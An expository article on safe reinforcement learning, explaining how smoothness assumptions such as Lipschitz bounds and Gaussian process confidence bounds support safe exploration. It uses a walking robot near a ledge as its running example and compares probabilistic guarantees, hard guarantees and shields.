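# Safe reinforcement learning from smoothness assumptions on dynamics: what they make possible and why they do not guarantee safety

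## Learning by trial and error when some errors are irreversible

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent tries an action, observes the result, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. This approach has produced expert players of backgammon and Go, games in which a loss does no harm and the next attempt starts from a fresh board. With robots, vehicles and power grids, a mistake can do damage that restarting can't undo. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that must also avoid certain disasters, and *safe exploration* is the part that deals with agents that must avoid them while still learning how their surroundings respond.

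One family of methods for safe exploration assumes that the system is smooth, meaning that similar actions in similar situations have similar consequences. If this holds, an agent can judge new situations by ones it has already been in, and researchers have proved theorems about safety for several of these methods. The theorems depend on the smoothness assumption, and usually on a number that measures how smooth the system is, but data from a real machine cannot fully confirm either.

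### A robot near a ledge

A two-legged robot on a raised platform, near the edge, has to learn to balance and walk. Its *state* s is everything about its present condition that affects what happens next: where it stands, how far it leans and how fast it is moving. Twenty times a second, the agent controlling it picks an *action* a, here a setting for the motors in the ankles and hips. The *dynamics* f are the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state, s′ = f(s, a). In a system with random disturbances, f gives probabilities for the next state instead. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, π. After each step the agent receives a *reward*, perhaps one point for staying upright and a little more for walking, and it looks for the policy that collects the most reward over time. An *episode* is one run, from the starting pose until time runs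 out or the robot falls. The states, actions, dynamics and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*.

If the agent knew f, it could compute a good policy without risk. Because it doesn't, it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) points out that common exploration methods take no account of danger. In one such method, ε-greedy, the agent takes a random action some small fraction ε of the time. In another, R-max, it treats whatever it has not tried often enough as though it gave the highest possible reward. On the platform, ε-greedy will sooner or later make the robot lurch at the wrong moment. R-max is worse because it steers the robot toward what it has tried least, which is the region past the edge.

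A designer can forbid this with a *safety constraint*, a condition that every state along the way must meet. For example, the robot's feet must be on the platform and no other part of it may touch the ground. Visiting a state that breaks the condition is a *safety violation*. Unlike a low reward, a violation cannot be made up for later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot offset a crash by driving well afterwards.

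### Irrecoverable states

Suppose the robot is leaning far out over the edge and tipping fast, with both feet still on the platform. It has broken no rule yet, but its motors are too weak to pull it back, so it will fall whatever the agent does.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time, even with full braking. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, illustrate "delayed danger" with a tightrope walker who has just lost balance but has not yet suffered any penalty.

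The distinction matters because identifying each kind of state takes different knowledge. An engineer can usually list the violations in advance (off the platform, on the floor). Listing the irrecoverable states would take knowledge of f, since whether the robot can still avoid a violation depends on how it responds to its motors. So even an agent with a complete list of violations doesn't know at first which states are irrecoverable, and ordinary experience is of little help, because the agent learns that a state is irrecoverable only after entering it. Thomas and colleagues make the problem more manageable by assuming that failure follows within some fixed number of steps once a state is irrecoverable. For the car, that number depends on how long it needs to stop. A planner with a perfect model could then avoid irrecoverable states by looking that many steps ahead, but the agent has no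 such model.

Staying safe therefore means staying within a region that the agent never has to leave. Roderick and colleagues call a set of state-action pairs *closed* if every state that can result from a pair in the set has at least one action that is also in the set. An agent that keeps to a closed set free of violations can continue forever without being forced into one. Many methods also require that the agent be able to return to where it started. Without that requirement, a robot could reach a safe spot that it cannot safely leave.

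### Safe while learning, or only afterwards

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning that respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "or" allows for two different goals, safety during learning and safety of the final policy. A method that meets only the second goal may send a robot off a ledge a thousand times before it learns a policy that never falls. This is acceptable if the falls happen in an accurate simulator, but on a real robot the damage is done before the safe policy exists.

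Much of the literature aims for a safe final policy rather than safety during learning. García and Fernández observed that this is true of most methods that build risk into the quantity the agent maximises. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise many newer algorithms for learning under constraints for the same reason. These algorithms satisfy the constraint once they have converged, but may violate it before then.

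Roderick and colleagues compared three ordinary exploration algorithms with safe ones in two small artificial worlds. One was a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, and the other was a simple platform game in which a badly judged jump can make a fall unavoidable some moments before it happens. The ordinary algorithms entered an average of 85, 915 and 5,016 unsafe states on the grid, and 83, 768 and 542 in the game. Algorithms that took only actions they had already established as safe entered none. These are toy problems, and the safe algorithms started from a region that the experimenters had guaranteed to be safe. The comparison is still fairer than it might look, because the ordinary algorithms had the same information about which situations resemble one another, although they used it only to learn faster.

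From here on, safety means safety during learning unless the text says otherwise.

### How safe exploration became a problem of its own

Work on risk in reinforcement learning goes back at least to the 1990s, when Heger proposed judging a policy by its worst outcome instead of its average one. But most theorems about exploration assumed that the environment was *ergodic*, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can eventually undo every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot return to its starting state after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any useful extent.

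Moldovan and Abbeel's remedy was to make returning home part of the definition of safety. A policy is δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, some return policy brings it back to its home state with probability at least δ, given the agent's current beliefs about the dynamics. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. They instead used a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, although it sometimes rules out safe exploration, and tested it on problems that included exploring Martian terrain. They also noted that the agent has to learn about states and actions *before* it visits them, so its beliefs about different places must be linked, an idea that much of the later work on smoothness develops.

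Three years later García and Fernández organised the scattered literature into two groups of methods. The first changes what the agent maximises, and the second changes how it explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then brought safe exploration to a wider audience in AI research. Hard-coded rules, such as one that makes a helicopter climb whenever it comes too close to the ground, were often enough to prevent disasters. But they work only when a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, which is hard to imagine for an agent that runs a power grid. One alternative in the paper is bounded exploration, which lets the agent experiment freely inside a region where even the worst action does limited harm. This leaves open how the agent could extend the region.

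### Two worlds that look the same so far

Suppose engineers have established that the robot, at its current location, recovers from any lean of up to 10 degrees if it uses certain motor settings. Those states and actions form the *initial safe set*, which the agent knows to be safe before learning starts. The agent needs some knowledge of this kind. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" for an agent that does not begin in a safe place, since its first action could be unsafe. In their setting, though, a single safe state is enough, provided that it has an action leading back to itself.

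Whatever learning algorithm the robot uses, it might be in either of two worlds. In world A, the robot's ankles are sound, and it recovers from a lean of 11 degrees much as it did from 10. In world B, a worn gear slips at anything beyond 10 degrees, and the robot topples over the edge. Within the initial safe set, every action has the same result and earns the same reward in both worlds.

As long as the robot stays inside the set, the agent receives the same data in A as in B, so the algorithm does the same thing in both worlds (or, if it uses random numbers, does the same things with the same probabilities). If the algorithm tries 11 degrees in world A, it also tries 11 degrees in world B, where the robot falls. If it never tries 11 degrees, the robot is safe in both worlds, but in world A it never learns anything that requires leaning further than 10 degrees. The choice of 11 degrees is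 arbitrary. If every exit from the initial safe set is fatal in world B, the chance of disaster there equals the chance that the algorithm ever leaves the set.

Even a million more trials below 10 degrees would not help the robot distinguish the two worlds. A better algorithm would not help either, because the argument does not depend on how the algorithm works. A camera might help by showing the robot the drop ahead, but only if the robot already has some idea of what a drop would do to it, which is knowledge about a place it has not been.

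The argument rules out a guarantee of safety that covers both worlds and still lets the agent explore. It does not show that the robot will fall, because most robots do not have the worn gear and can often lean a little further without falling.

Plaut and colleagues present essentially the same difficulty as the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way of knowing which is which. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a harsher result about agents whose performance is certain to approach the best achievable in every environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Unless the true environment offers near-perfect reward forever, the agent will with probability 1 either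 be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. Losing that ability would be a severe handicap for a capable agent in the real world. The performance standard is also forgiving, since an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as any agent could from inside the trap.

### An assumption to tell the worlds apart

Something other than the agent's own trials has to rule out world B. Plaut and colleagues sort the possibilities into assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. The first assumption is false for a robot near a ledge. Asking for help still requires an assumption about the unknown, because the agent has to recognise when it needs help. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent judges this by similarity: what a mentor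 did in one situation is assumed to be nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss no greater than a constant times the distance between them. This assumption is not enough in general. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that, in the worst case, an agent that does not keep consulting its mentor at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The agent can safely become independent only if the mentor's behaviour also belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

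Smoothness of the dynamics is a similarity assumption of this kind, applied to the system itself. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) require the dynamics to be Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. They explain that if a system can jump, a slight change of policy can produce drastically different behaviour, and measurements in one place are little use for predicting what happens in the next.

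For the robot, such a limit excludes the sudden slip of world B. If the robot recovers from 10 degrees by a wide margin, and its response can change only by a limited amount with each extra degree, the agent can conclude that 10.5 degrees is safe without having tried it. It cannot conclude the same about 20 degrees, but it can try 10.5, measure what happens, and use the new measurement to infer which angles beyond 10.5 are safe.

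An agent can also use analogies to predict what will happen in situations it hasn't tried. Roderick and colleagues give their agent explicit ones, such as that a step on a practice rope near the ground moves the walker just as a step on the high rope would. The designer must know which situations correspond. A smoothness bound requires less specific knowledge, which is much of its appeal, but the designer still needs a basis for choosing the bound. If the robot has the worn gear, the conclusion about 10.5 degrees is wrong, and no measurement below 10 degrees would reveal the error.

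## What it means for dynamics to be smooth

The worn gear of world B makes the robot's response jump at 10 degrees. Several assumptions rule out such a jump, but some let an agent conclude more than others. We can compare them using a simplified robot whose state is a single number, its lean in degrees, and whose motor setting is fixed. The dynamics are then a function f that maps the current lean to the lean one control step later. The agent has measured f(10) = 8, so the robot was recovering at 10 degrees. The agent considers a lean safe to try if the next lean will be 10 degrees or less.

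### Continuity and Lipschitz continuity

A function f is *continuous* at x if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε whenever |x′ − x| < δ. Since f(10) = 8, continuity at 10 degrees with ε = 2 guarantees that all leans close enough to 10 lead back to less than 10. But the definition gives no value for δ. It could be 5 degrees or a millionth of a degree, and the agent can only find out by trying. Suppose the gear slips gradually, so that the next lean rises from 8 to 25 degrees as the present lean goes from 10 to 10.001. This f is continuous but as dangerous as the jump. Whatever the agent has measured, some continuous function fits all the measurements and still leads to a fall at the next new state.

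*Lipschitz continuity* supplies the missing distance. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L |x − x′| for all x and x′.

If L = 1.5, the next lean from 10.5 degrees is at most 8 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 8.75, and every lean from 10 up to about 11.3 is safe to try. If L = 20, the same measurement only shows that leans up to 10.1 are safe. The gradual slip is Lipschitz continuous too, with a constant of 17,000, so knowing only that some L exists helps the agent no more than knowing that the dynamics are continuous. The agent needs the value of L or an upper bound on it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that L is known. A bound that is larger than necessary is still valid, but it makes the agent more cautious.

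If f is differentiable on an interval and its derivative never exceeds L in absolute value, then f is Lipschitz continuous there with constant L, because the change in f between two points is its slope added up along the way. A Lipschitz continuous function can still have kinks where it is not differentiable. The function |x| has L = 1 but no derivative at 0, and a motor that reaches its maximum torque can put a similar kink into the dynamics. Differentiability alone does not guarantee a Lipschitz constant. For example, the slope of x² grows without limit, so no L works on the whole real line. Continuity does not guarantee one either, even on a short interval, since the square root of x is continuous from 0 to 1 but infinitely steep at 0.

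### Local constants, units and distances

A *global* Lipschitz constant must hold everywhere, including where the function is steepest, while a *local* one must hold only in a chosen region. The function x² needs L = 20 between 0 and 10, but only L = 2 between 0 and 1. The torque that gravity exerts on a pendulum is proportional to the sine of its angle from the vertical, so it changes fastest with the angle when the pendulum is vertical and half as fast at 60 degrees. An agent that keeps the pendulum between 60 and 90 degrees can therefore halve the constant for this part of the dynamics, which doubles the distance over which each measurement is informative.

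Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) argue in *PACSBO* that this matters especially for safe learning, because functions may be roughest in the unsafe regions, for instance where the system is unstable. A global constant has to cover those regions even though the agent is meant to stay out of them. Berkenkamp and colleagues used local constants in their experiments for a function that measures how far the system is from its goal, and report that this greatly sped up exploration without affecting the guarantee. But a local constant is valid only inside its region, so one that holds for leans up to 10 degrees can't be used to judge a lean of 10.5 degrees.

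The value of L also depends on the units. If the robot's margin of safety shrinks by at most 3 centimetres per degree of lean, it shrinks by at most 172 centimetres per radian. The choice of units doesn't affect safety when there is a single input, because distances in radians are smaller by the same factor. But it can make a large difference when there are several inputs, because the agent has to combine differences in lean, speed and motor setting into a single distance.

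The distance between two points can be measured in several ways. The *1-norm* adds up the absolute differences between their coordinates, the *Euclidean norm* is the straight-line distance, and the *maximum norm* takes the largest absolute difference. The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the 1-norm, √2 in the Euclidean norm and 2 in the maximum norm. If f can fall by 1 from its measured value and still be safe, the agent can establish the safety of a diamond of area 2 around the measured point using the 1-norm, a disc of area 1.57 using the Euclidean norm, or a square of area 1 using the maximum norm. For a function that depends on x₁ alone, with a constant of 1 in all three norms, the square is the largest region, with an area of 4.

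A constant therefore means little without its norm. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the 1-norm, while *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) uses the Euclidean norm. Changing the units of a single input can do more harm than choosing an unsuitable norm. If x₂ is a speed and its units are changed from degrees per second to radians per second, the function becomes x₁ + 57.3x₂ and its constant in the 1-norm rises from 1 to 57.3. The algorithm applies this constant to the lean x₁ as well, so each measurement now covers a range of leans only 1/57 as wide.

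### Dynamics, safety scores and policies

Papers on safe exploration make smoothness assumptions about different functions, including the dynamics and the *safety function*. The safety function scores how safe a state is, for example by the distance in centimetres from the robot's foot to the edge. A state is safe if its score is above a threshold. The policy can also be smooth or abrupt.

Berkenkamp and colleagues require both the dynamics and the policy to be smooth. They write the dynamics as a known physical model plus an unknown error, each with its own Lipschitz constant, and the sum of the two, L_f, is the constant for the full dynamics. The policy matters because the action depends on the state, so an abrupt policy can make a smooth system behave abruptly. If two states are a distance d apart and the policy has constant L_π, the two actions differ by at most L_π d. In the 1-norm,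 the state-action pairs are then at most (1 + L_π)d apart, and the next states at most L_f(1 + L_π)d apart. With L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 3, that bound is 6d. Designers can examine the policy because they built it. Berkenkamp and colleagues used a neural network and computed a cautious estimate of its constant.

Many other papers assume only that the safety function is smooth and take the dynamics as known. Murali and colleagues do this, with a Mars rover as their example. Their agent knows exactly where each action leads but has to learn which places are safe and which are rewarding. It also knows a Lipschitz constant for each of these two functions. Assuming known dynamics is reasonable for a rover that drives predictably over unfamiliar ground. The robot on the platform has the opposite problem, because its designers know where the edge is but not how the robot responds to its motors. If the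 safety function has constant L_c and the dynamics have constant L_f, the safety score of the next state can change by at most L_c L_f per unit of change in the present state and action. Without a bound on the dynamics, a smooth safety function does not help the agent predict the result of an untried action.

Fiedler and colleagues study algorithms that tune a controller's settings without modeling states. The unknown function maps a choice of settings to how well the machine performed with them, so the smoothness assumption concerns a summary of a whole run.

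### Gaussian process regression

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the dynamics at a new state can differ from those at observed states, but it doesn't provide a best guess. Many methods get both a guess and an estimate of its error from *Gaussian process regression*, a statistical technique for predicting an unknown function from noisy measurements.

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. If one draws a function from it and reads off its values at any finite set of inputs, those values follow a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the average value at each input, and a *kernel* k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, or how strongly they vary together. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

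k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / ℓ²).

The squared-exponential kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The *length scale* ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be and still be informative about each other. (Some authors write 2ℓ² in the denominator, so length scales from different papers are not always comparable.) The Matérn kernels, another common family, have an extra parameter for roughness. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) stress in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that choosing a kernel means choosing a degree of smoothness. Functions drawn with a squared-exponential kernel are infinitely differentiable, while those drawn with a Matérn kernel have only limited smoothness.

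The distribution before any data is the *prior*, and conditioning on the data turns it into the *posterior*. Suppose the agent has measured values y = (y₁, …, y_t) at inputs x₁, …, x_t, with noise of variance λ, and that the prior mean is zero. The posterior mean μ and standard deviation σ at a new input x are given by

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

where K is the table of covariances between the measured inputs, k(x) lists the covariances between x and each of them, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted combination of the measurements, with most weight usually on those nearby.

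For the robot, let the unknown function be the error in the engineers' own prediction of the next lean. The agent measures an error of 0.5 degrees at a lean of 10 degrees. With ℓ = 2 and λ = 0.01, the formulas give:

| Lean (degrees) | Predicted error μ | Standard deviation σ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 10.5 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 12 | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Far from the data, the prediction returns to the prior. If the engineers set ℓ to 8 instead of 2, the standard deviation at 12 degrees drops from 0.93 to 0.36 with no new measurements. The formula for σ also does not contain y, so as long as the kernel and λ stay fixed, even a very surprising measurement changes the prediction but not the stated uncertainty.

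### The RKHS norm

Every kernel also defines a set of functions, its *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* or RKHS. The set consists of weighted sums of copies of the kernel, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x), together with the limits of such sums. The size of a function in this space is its *RKHS norm* ‖f‖, where

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm is large if the function takes large values or changes quickly. Suppose f has to equal 1 at one input and −1 at another, and the kernel is squared-exponential with ℓ = 1. The smallest norm f can have is 1.43 if the inputs are 2 apart and 14.2 if they are 0.1 apart. A *bounded RKHS norm* assumption states that f belongs to the space of a stated kernel and that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known number B.

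Whether this makes f Lipschitz continuous depends on the kernel. *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Fiedler, 2023) starts from a classic result that f(x) and f(x′) differ by at most ‖f‖ times a distance defined by the kernel, √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)). For the squared-exponential kernel, this distance is at most √2 |x − x′| / ℓ, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 B/ℓ in the usual distance |x − x′|. In the example above, a norm of 14.2 gives L = 20, the slope needed to get from 1 to −1 within a distance of 0.1.

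If the kernel is only Lipschitz continuous, Fiedler proves a weaker bound, in which the change in f is at most a multiple of the square root of the distance between inputs. Halving the safety margin then cuts the distance that the agent can safely move to a quarter. The rough Matérn kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) is Lipschitz continuous, but on an interval around 0 its space contains |x|^(3/4), which is infinitely steep at 0 and so has no Lipschitz constant. Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a differentiable kernel.

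A Lipschitz function need not have a bounded norm. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but a kink at zero. Every function in the squared-exponential kernel's space is infinitely differentiable, so |x| does not satisfy the norm assumption for any B. Murali and colleagues therefore describe their Lipschitz condition as milder than a bounded norm, and add that L can be more intuitive to estimate.

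### A random function or a fixed one

Gaussian process regression is compatible with two different assumptions about f, and Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009) analysed both in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*. The Bayesian assumption is that f is drawn at random from the prior. Under the frequentist assumption, f is a fixed function with a bounded RKHS norm, and only the measurement noise is random.

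The Bayesian reading puts no firm limit on steepness. With a squared-exponential kernel and ℓ = 2, the slope of f at any given lean is normally distributed with standard deviation √2/ℓ, or 0.71. The probability of a slope steeper than 2.1 in either direction is about 0.3%. On a bounded region, a function drawn from this prior therefore satisfies any given Lipschitz bound only with probability less than one. Functions drawn from a prior with the rough kernel exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ) are nowhere differentiable and have no Lipschitz constant.

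A probability of safety means different things on the two readings. If a Bayesian analysis puts the chance of an accident at 1%, that figure is an average over all the robots possible under the prior, and one robot in a hundred could be certain to fall. On the frequentist reading, the 1% applies to the actual robot, including its worn gear, if its dynamics satisfy the norm bound.

Kanagawa and colleagues explain that when a kernel's RKHS is infinite-dimensional, as it is for the usual kernels, a draw from the prior falls outside it with probability 1 and so has no bounded norm. Roughly, a draw is a sum of infinitely many basis functions with independent random weights, and each weight adds 1 on average to the squared norm, so the total is infinite. They warn that this is an intuition and not a proof. Under suitable conditions, the draws do belong to a slightly larger RKHS. With a Matérn kernel,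 for example, their order of smoothness is lower than that of the functions in the kernel's own RKHS by half the number of inputs. But Steinwart (2024), in *When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space?*, shows that in many cases no RKHS contains the draws. A safety theorem that assumes a bounded norm therefore does not automatically hold for dynamics drawn from the prior, or the reverse.

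### The confidence multiplier

Most of the safety theorems use the frequentist reading, with the Gaussian process serving only as a way to calculate predictions. They need an error bound of the form

|f(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ β_t σ_t(x) for all inputs x and all times t,

which has to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor β_t is the *confidence multiplier*. The familiar rule of two standard deviations is not enough here, as Fiedler and colleagues explain, because it applies to one input at a time and assumes that f is random. An agent relies on its bounds at a great many inputs, and it uses earlier results to decide where to measure next.

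The case without noise shows where β comes from. Kanagawa and colleagues prove that σ(x) is then exactly the largest error that the prediction at x can have if f has norm 1. If the norm is at most B, the error is at most Bσ(x), with certainty. Noise adds a second term. In a version that a program can evaluate from its data,

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K_t/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Here B is the assumed upper bound on ‖f‖. R describes the size of the noise, whose extreme values must be no more likely than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, and λ is the noise variance entered into the regression. The determinant, written det, grows as measurements accumulate, and more slowly when they repeat what the agent already knew. A smaller permitted failure probability δ makes β larger. An older version, which Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most commonly used in theory, is

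β_t = B + R √( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

It replaces the determinant with the *maximum information gain* γ, the most the agent could learn about f from a given number of measurements, wherever it took them. γ can be hard to compute and makes the bound more conservative.

In the robot example, with one measurement, R = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, setting B = 1 gives β = 4.3. At a lean of 10.5 degrees, the error in the engineers' prediction is then 0.47 degrees, plus or minus 1.5. With the same measurement but B = 10, β rises to 13.3 and the range widens to plus or minus 4.7 degrees. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the algorithm is overcautious if B is too high and may explore unsafely if B is too low. Their method for estimating B from data needs a further assumption.

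Real dynamics have several outputs, one for each state variable. Berkenkamp and colleagues add up the standard deviations for these variables to get σ(s, a). They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total error ‖f(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖₁ is at most βσ(s, a) for every state, action and amount of data. A model that meets this condition is *calibrated*. Their proof that the system stays safe uses only calibration and the Lipschitz constants, so another kind of model could replace the Gaussian process if its designers could show that it was calibrated.

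## What counts as a safety guarantee

If the model is calibrated and the Lipschitz constant is valid, researchers can prove that a learning robot stays safe with a probability of, say, 95%. They disagree about whether to call this a guarantee, partly because people use the word for claims of very different strength. One way to compare these claims is to ask what would follow if the robot on the platform fell once.

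| Claim about the robot, from weak to strong | What a single fall would refute |
|---|---|
| It fell less often in tests than other robots did | Nothing |
| On average, it falls at most once in a hundred episodes | Nothing |
| If certain assumptions are true, the chance that it ever falls while learning is at most 5% | Nothing for certain, but the fall is evidence against the assumptions |
| If certain assumptions are true, it never falls | At least one assumption, unless the proof contains a mistake |
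| It never falls in a stated mathematical model, and a computer has checked the proof | The match between the model and the robot |

### From test results to checked proofs

Test results support only a weak claim, even when there are no accidents. A robot that completes 1,000 independent episodes without falling could still have a true fall rate of up to 0.3% per episode, at 95% confidence, and this bound holds only while conditions stay the same. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles safely. Its record would mean less if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

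Many algorithms limit unsafe behavior only on average. The agent incurs a cost whenever it does something unsafe, and the expected total cost of an episode must stay below a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular ways to state a safety requirement. An average limit leaves individual episodes almost unrestricted. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which one action earns a point but does a unit of damage, and another action stops both the reward and the damage. If the expected damage may be at most 5 units, the best policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6 at each step. A sixth of its episodes do no damage, and a third do more than 5 units. A policy that must stay within 5 units in every episode takes the damaging action five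 times and then stops, earning the same average reward.

A strict enough limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the risk of an accident, because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than that number. If the expected number is at most 0.05, the probability of any unsafe step is at most 5%. But the limit can also exclude policies that are safe enough. A robot that falls in 1% of episodes and then lies on the floor for 20 unsafe steps averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode, so a limit of 0.05 excludes it even though its risk is well below 5%.

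*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that can place the limit on the probability of an accident. The algorithm improves a policy in many small updates, and a theorem bounds how far the policy's risk can exceed the limit during these updates. If the estimates behind each update have a 0.1% chance of being too inaccurate, the bound holds with 90% confidence over 100 updates, but the theorem gives no confidence over 1,000. Reducing the chance of error at each update fixes this but requires somewhat more trial runs. Even when the bound holds, a policy that meets the limit may have an accident in some episodes.

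The last three rows of the table concern theorems. A theorem that safety holds if stated assumptions are true is a *conditional guarantee*. When it holds only with high probability, an accident could happen even if the assumptions are true, but it should still make the engineers less confident in them. Suppose they were 80% sure of the assumptions and thought a fall had a 50% chance of happening if the assumptions were false. If the theorem allows a 5% chance of a fall, they should be at most 29% sure of the assumptions after seeing one.

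A conditional guarantee with certainty always holds when its assumptions are true, so chance cannot explain a failure. For example, the noise-free error bound for Gaussian processes states that if the dynamics have an RKHS norm of at most B, no prediction is wrong by more than Bσ. A larger error proves that at least one assumption is false, but does not show which. Checking the proof by computer does not strengthen the bound, but it makes a mistake in the reasoning very unlikely, so after an accident engineers can concentrate on the model, the sensors and any software that the proof did not cover.

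### Soft, probabilistic and hard

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the field into three groups. With *soft constraints*, the agent may try any action, and safety is represented only in the quantity it maximises or in constraints on that optimisation. These methods need no model of the dynamics, but the agent can behave unsafely during training, especially at the start. Methods with *probabilistic guarantees* restrict the agent's actions using probabilistic models or models built from data, and they occasionally miss an unsafe action. *Hard guarantees* require that the agent take only verified actions, during and after training. The paper calls only this last group "provably safe".

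The survey classifies the methods of Turchetta and colleagues and of Berkenkamp and colleagues, which use data to expand a small safe set, as offering probabilistic guarantees. For two other methods, which plan ahead with Gaussian process models, it considers hard guarantees impossible to prove. But it lists these two as provably safe because they could offer hard guarantees if one assumed deterministic dynamics with bounded disturbances. A method can therefore move from one group to another under additional assumptions, without any change in how the robot behaves.

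Some hard guarantees also assume smoothness. A *control barrier function* measures how far a state is from danger, and the controller limits how quickly that value may fall. The usual theory requires the dynamics to be locally Lipschitz continuous, but only to ensure that the equations of motion have a unique solution. Designers use the equations to predict what happens in untried states, so they do not have to extrapolate from measurements.

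In simulations of a pendulum and of a drone flying in a vertical plane, Krasowski and colleagues recorded no safety violations with any provably safe method, while the unprotected algorithms still had some after converging. The researchers had computed the safe states assuming bounded disturbances, and the disturbances in the drone simulation were bounded. The result confirms that the programs implement the theory correctly, but not that a real drone would never meet a gust stronger than the assumed bound.

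### How a shield works

A *shield* is a component that checks each proposed action against a model and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one for a delivery drone on a grid. Engineers supply a list of forbidden states, here the squares with buildings, and a model that contains every possible result of every action. For example, flying north might take the drone one square north or, in a wind, one square north-east.

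The program starts by marking the forbidden squares. It then marks every square from which, whatever the drone does, the wind could push it into a marked square, and repeats this until no more squares qualify. The shield allows an action only if all its possible results are unmarked squares, and the learning algorithm chooses freely among the allowed actions. The marked squares resemble irrecoverable states, but they also include squares from which the drone would crash only if the wind blew the wrong way.

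In one test the model included a second drone that always tried to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned to deliver packages much faster than an unshielded agent did.

The model must include everything that affects safety but can leave out the rest, such as the drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". For the robot near the ledge, the engineers would need to know much about f in advance. If they model the ankles as sound, the shield allows a lean of 11 degrees, and a robot with the worn gear falls. If they allow for a slip, the shield blocks that lean on every robot for as long as they keep that model. A shield relies on what engineers already know about the dynamics, whereas smoothness-based methods are meant to extend that knowledge during learning.

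### Per-step and joint confidence

Sometimes every useful action carries some risk, so Könighofer and colleagues also describe shields that allow a small chance of an accident. They use a simple example to show how a limit on each decision can fail over a whole run. An agent makes four decisions, each between action A, which is safe, and action B, which causes an accident with probability 10%. The total risk is supposed to be at most 10%. The shield allows B at every step, because the agent could take B once and A from then on, which would keep the risk from that point at 10%. An agent that takes B all four times has an accident with probability 34%. A shield could track the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

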